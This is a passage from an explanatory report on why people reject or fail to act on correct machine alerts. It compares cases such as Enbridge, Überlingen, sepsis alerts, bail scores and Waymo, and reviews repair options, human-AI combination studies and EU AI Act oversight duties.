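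How long a reviewer can take depends on what happens during the wait. A stopped Waymo is already doing the safe thing, so its remote assistant should be able to take as long as necessary, and the company should not reward quick answers. A possible gun is more urgent, but three people at Kenwood reached the right answer in about two minutes. A gun alert that nobody reviews within a set time should go automatically to another reviewer, so that a missed message does not leave a real gun unreported.

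Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms. Waymo could compare those recordings with its assistants' answers, measure how often the assistants wrongly reply "No", and use that rate to decide when one person's answer is enough to let a car move.

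## What the cases share, where they differ and which repairs worked

After a Waymo had stopped correctly, a person only had to give it the right answer about a bus in plain view, whereas a bail judge has to weigh a forecast that nobody can verify for a single defendant. Differences like this help determine which repairs could work.

| Case | Step that failed | Who held authority | Time available | How often such alerts are false | How surely the machine was right | Repair |
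|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enbridge pipeline | Staff blamed a vapour gap | The line operator | Minutes to limit the spill | 99 in 100, by one consultant's estimate | Beyond doubt once oil appeared | Staff treat alarms as leaks until they disprove them |
| Überlingen collision | The crew obeyed the controller instead | The flight crew | 36 seconds | Most orders do not precede a collision | Beyond doubt, because the aircraft collided | The machine's order outranks the controller's |
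| Capita breach | The alert waited for 58 hours | Unclear, since analysts may have had to ask others | About four hours | Not published | Beyond doubt, because an intruder stole data | More analysts on each shift |
| Breast screening | Radiologists dismissed the flag | A group of radiologists | No immediate deadline | 96% of the AI flags that London readers dismissed | Confirmed by later diagnosis, though some marks were misplaced | An AI score decides how many people read the images |
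| Sepsis and deterioration | Doctors dismissed alerts or nurses did not escalate | The doctor, for treatment | Hours | About three in four patients flagged by TREWS | Fairly sure, but doctors lack an agreed definition | A remote nurse takes the alert to the ward |
| Bail | Judges overrode the recommendation | The judge | Usually under five minutes | About 71% of defendants released despite a flag behaved well | Testable only across many defendants | Release by default, which Kentucky judges often overruled |
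| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI decided against a police referral | OpenAI for the ban, the police for a visit | Eight months | Not published | Right about a rule violation, unproven about a planned attack | Looser criteria for referrals |
| Waymo and Kenwood | An assistant answered wrongly, and a cancellation did not stop the police | The assistant in practice, the school reviewers on paper | Ample for a stopped car, minutes for a possible gun | Over 99% of forwarded gun alerts needed no police call | Right in Austin, wrong at Kenwood | Software updates at Waymo, retraining at Kenwood |

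In every case with available figures, most alerts were false or needless, so people who rejected a correct alert were often repeating a response that had been right many times before.

Having more time did not stop people from rejecting correct alerts. The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute and Enbridge's staff had all night, yet both stuck with the first account they heard. Time helped only when somebody used it to look for evidence against that account, as Enbridge's morning operator did.

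The less certain an organisation can be that a machine's alerts are right, the less it can justify requiring staff to act on them. Engineers can test a collision-avoidance system in thousands of simulated encounters before pilots are told to obey it. OpenAI cannot test its violence flags this way, so if it required reviewers to report every flagged user, it would be doing so without knowing how often the flags are wrong.

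### Disbelief and missing authority need different repairs

Suppose software correctly flags 100 sepsis patients at each of two hospitals, and 40 at each get prompt treatment. At the first hospital, staff believe 50 of the alerts and act on 40 of them. At the second, they believe 80 but can get a doctor for only 40.

| Repair | Patients treated promptly at the first hospital | Patients treated promptly at the second hospital |
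|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Staff believe every correct alert | 80 | 50 |
| Every believed alert leads to treatment | 50 | 80 |

A manager who knows only that 60 patients went without prompt treatment cannot tell which repair to choose. The hospital would also have to record whether staff believed each alert and when they asked for help.

Better accuracy, a visible reason for the flag or a reading from another instrument can persuade someone who doubts an alert. None of these would have helped the Karlsruhe controllers, who already believed their conflict alert. They needed a working phone line or permission to instruct the aircraft themselves. If the plaintiffs are right about Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's investigators were in a similar position, and a more accurate classifier would not have helped them because they already believed the flag.

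There is one partial exception. More precise alerts free up time, so they can help an overloaded team that already believes its alerts.

Authority can also affect judgement. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those with one. The study measured how people felt, so it does not prove that they examined the evidence less carefully. Still, an analyst who can only raise a ticket has less reason to investigate an alert thoroughly than one who can isolate the machine.

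### Six kinds of repair

The repairs differ in whom they help and in how much is known about their results.

| Repair | Helps someone who disbelieves the flag | Helps someone who believes it but cannot act | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's order takes priority | Yes, if people comply | Yes, if a conflicting order was the obstacle | None that isolates the rule |
| Action by default unless someone vetoes it | Yes | Yes | A randomised screening trial of a related design |
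| Authority assigned in advance | No | Yes | None that isolates it |
| Specialist intermediary | Partly | Yes | Lower mortality across 19 hospitals, and a small randomised sepsis trial |
| Fewer, more precise alerts | Yes | Only by freeing time | Mostly simulations and indirect comparisons |
| Routine audit of overrides | Yes, over time | Only by exposing the problem | None in the field |

It is hard to tell how much the rule giving TCAS priority has helped. The estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk about fivefold is for the equipment, not the rule. Measuring the rule's effect from EUROCONTROL's compliance figures would require comparable figures from before 2003.

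A default determines what happens to the alerts that nobody reaches in time. If Capita's software had isolated a laptop whenever an hour passed without an answer, the default would have settled roughly three-quarters of such alerts. In Kentucky, by contrast, a judge looked at every case, and the default of release without money bail changed little. Defaults have much more effect when people are absent or busy than when someone considers each case and can easily choose otherwise.

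The best outcome evidence for this kind of design comes from the MASAI screening trial, in which a high AI score automatically brought in a second radiologist. But the software also marked suspicious areas, so the trial's benefits may not come from the automatic step. That step was also mild, since a second reading takes only a few minutes. Stopping a car or isolating a laptop is easy to reverse, so all three are better defaults than an arrest.

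Assigning authority in advance, the obvious repair for a stranded alert, may change little. Enbridge's operators already had final authority to stop the line, and ward nurses could already call the rapid response team, but both groups deferred to colleagues with higher rank or more experience. An organisation that wants people to use their authority therefore has to protect them when they are wrong. It should also check that the authority works in practice, since the reviewers at Kenwood could cancel an alert but had no way to stop the police.

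The evidence is strongest for specialist intermediaries, based on Kaiser's remote nurses and the sepsis trial that also notified a pharmacist. But Enbridge's analyst was a specialist intermediary too, and made matters worse. The important difference is probably what happens after the review. Kaiser's nurse contacts a colleague who examines the patient, whereas Enbridge's team treated the analyst's opinion as a reason not to send anyone to look.

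Making alerts rarer and more precise is a plausible way to get people to act on them, but the evidence is mixed. Radiologists acted more often on PRAIM's more selective warnings than on ScreenTrustCAD's flags. However, air traffic controllers who received more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones.

### Auditing overrides without discouraging them

Auditors check past decisions against what happened later. Audits would probably have shown Enbridge that staff routinely exceeded the ten-minute limit. An audit needs to be fairly large to find rare mistakes. If 2% of rejected flags were true, an auditor who checked 50 of them at random would have about a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. Checking 150 would reduce that chance to about 5%.

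Some organisations instead make people justify each override, as Allegheny County does by requiring a supervisor's approval to skip a mandatory investigation. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* lists written justification and supervisor approval among measures researchers still need to evaluate. Such rules could easily backfire. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who must file a report after an override may let a wrong output stand if they think they cannot explain their objection well.

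Even a little extra effort can have this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took more work. Auditing a sample of both acceptances and rejections after the decision avoids making one choice more work than the other.

### Higher compliance also means obeying wrong flags

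A repair that only makes people act on more flags will also make them act on more false ones. In the worked example from the opening section, a machine raised 90 true flags and 1,998 false ones. If pressure from managers led operators to act on an extra 10% of all flags, they would catch nine more events and take about 200 more needless actions, or about 22 per extra event. If a second instrument instead helped them act on an extra 30% of the true flags and only an extra 5% of the false ones, they would catch 27 more events and take about 100 more needless actions, or fewer than four per extra event.

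Both changes raise compliance, so the compliance rate alone cannot show which one has happened. An organisation has to count both the correct alerts that people rejected and the false alerts that they followed, then use the action threshold to weight the two kinds of error.

The American military has experienced both kinds of error with similar equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot missile defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, so it fired at targets that met set criteria unless a person stopped it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved misidentified coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the shot, and the person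 did. Years of training to react quickly and trust the system had made the confirmation almost worthless.

The Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement. The crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655. A few incidents under wartime stress cannot show which policy causes fewer deaths, but they do show that neither trusting the machine more nor trusting it less is a complete solution.

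### How much people add to a machine's judgement

Operators who could tell right flags from wrong ones would do better than a machine working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

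| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Human and AI together, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human and AI together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| The same, where the human alone was better | +0.46 |

People did better with the AI's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. A possible reason appears in the last two rows. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

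People are least able to catch a detector's mistakes where it outperforms them, which is a problem for anyone who wants a human check on a very accurate one. They may still catch some mistakes if they have information that the machine lacks, as the child-protection workers in Allegheny County did. But if they have only the image or record that the machine used, and the machine is better at reading it, asking them to overrule the machine when it seems wrong is unlikely to improve the results.

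The average loss does not appear in every set of studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23. But it reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI that draws on 420 papers. Across the 171 results that allowed the comparison, humans and AI together scored 0.35 below the better of the two alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors.

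The two analyses differ on explanations. Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the update people gained more from an AI that gave explanations. Comparisons between experiments cannot establish that the explanations caused the gain, so an organisation whose staff reject correct flags should test whether explanations help before relying on them.

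Dividing the work looks more promising. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few for a clear result. The update found better performance where people and AI divided the work, though this too is only an association. That finding fits the results of the MASAI trial and the chest X-ray experiment.

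Many detection chains, however, need a person to act. Sepsis software cannot examine a patient, and a classifier cannot visit a user's home. Comparison with the AI alone matters most where the machine could take the action itself, such as by isolating a laptop or flying an avoidance manoeuvre.

### What happens after the hundredth alert

Most experiments on AI advice measure people's first few encounters with a system, whereas an operator may see the same alert for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They split the total effect of an algorithm into two parts:

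total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when somebody uses the algorithm for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it on every earlier case. Suppose that a new sepsis alert at first raises the share of patients who get prompt treatment by ten percentage points, but nurses' growing fatigue later cuts that gain by eight points, leaving a total effect of two. A short trial would make the alert look successful, while one that began a year later might make it look useless. If the hospital knew both effects, it would know that the alert can work and that it should deal with the fatigue.

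Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the algorithm after long use with people who never had it. To measure this and the other effects, they propose randomly assigning staff to start and stop using an algorithm at different times. The more common method, switching the algorithm on and off between cases, can give biased results because a person's experience with one case carries over to the next. The bail trial in Dane County randomised by case. Its researchers tested for carry-over and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

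People can learn whether an adviser deserves trust if they find out when it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured whether the assistant could change the participant's mind in the fifth.

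| | Persuaded by a previously helpful assistant | Persuaded by a previously unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the two kinds of assistant were about equally persuasive, so people had learned nothing from four conversations with an assistant that was always wrong. With feedback, people learned mostly to distrust bad assistants. Trust tended to start high and fall after errors, rather than grow after successes.

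The task was easier than an alarm operator's in one respect, because participants only had to learn whether a source was generally good or bad. An operator has to find the few true flags from a source that is usually wrong, and feedback alone might teach the operator to ignore that source altogether. To prevent this, the feedback would have to include rejected flags that turned out to be true, which organisations are least likely to trace. This is a strong argument for sending audit results back to the people who made the decisions.

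### What the law requires

Many governments have responded to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green examined 41 such policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt bad algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can then blame the operator.

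Green gives the example of an innocent man arrested in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the evidence and decide whether to approve the algorithm's use.

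The demand for evidence is sound, and few of the organisations in these eight cases could have met it. But Green's advice to abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides suits bail decisions better than alarms. A court can decide bail without a score, whereas a pipeline company without leak-detection software would have to wait for somebody to see the oil. Leak alarms can therefore be worth keeping even if 99 in 100 are false.

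The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed oversight duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the text that Sterz and colleagues quote, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits and interpret its output, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

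These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 deals mainly with people who trust machines too much. It requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias but does not mention the opposite tendency, to reject correct output. It also protects the overseer's power to override the system, which a radiologist uses when dismissing a correct flag. Its requirement to help overseers interpret output could reduce such mistakes, but a provider could supply an override button and a warning about automation bias without measuring how many correct flags overseers reject.

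Article 26 comes closer to addressing stranded alerts because it mentions authority and support. A company that left one analyst to handle 200 alerts a day would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support. However, the authority to oversee a system may not include the authority to act on its output. An overseer may be free to accept or reject an alert but still need a manager's permission to shut down a server.

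Sterz and colleagues offer a more precise test. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects. The Karlsruhe controllers lacked this.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation and the options. The Zurich controller did not know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend.
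- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive. Exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine this.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk. Judges who detain more people just before an election may be protecting themselves instead.

All four conditions are necessary, so strengthening one does not make up for the lack of another. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to job design and recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy to help overseers stay attentive and motivated.

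The test is harder to apply when several people share the work. Enbridge's operator, analyst and shift leads together had nearly everything that effective oversight requires. An organisation that checks each overseer separately could miss this kind of failure, so it should also check whether the person with the power to act gets the evidence in time.
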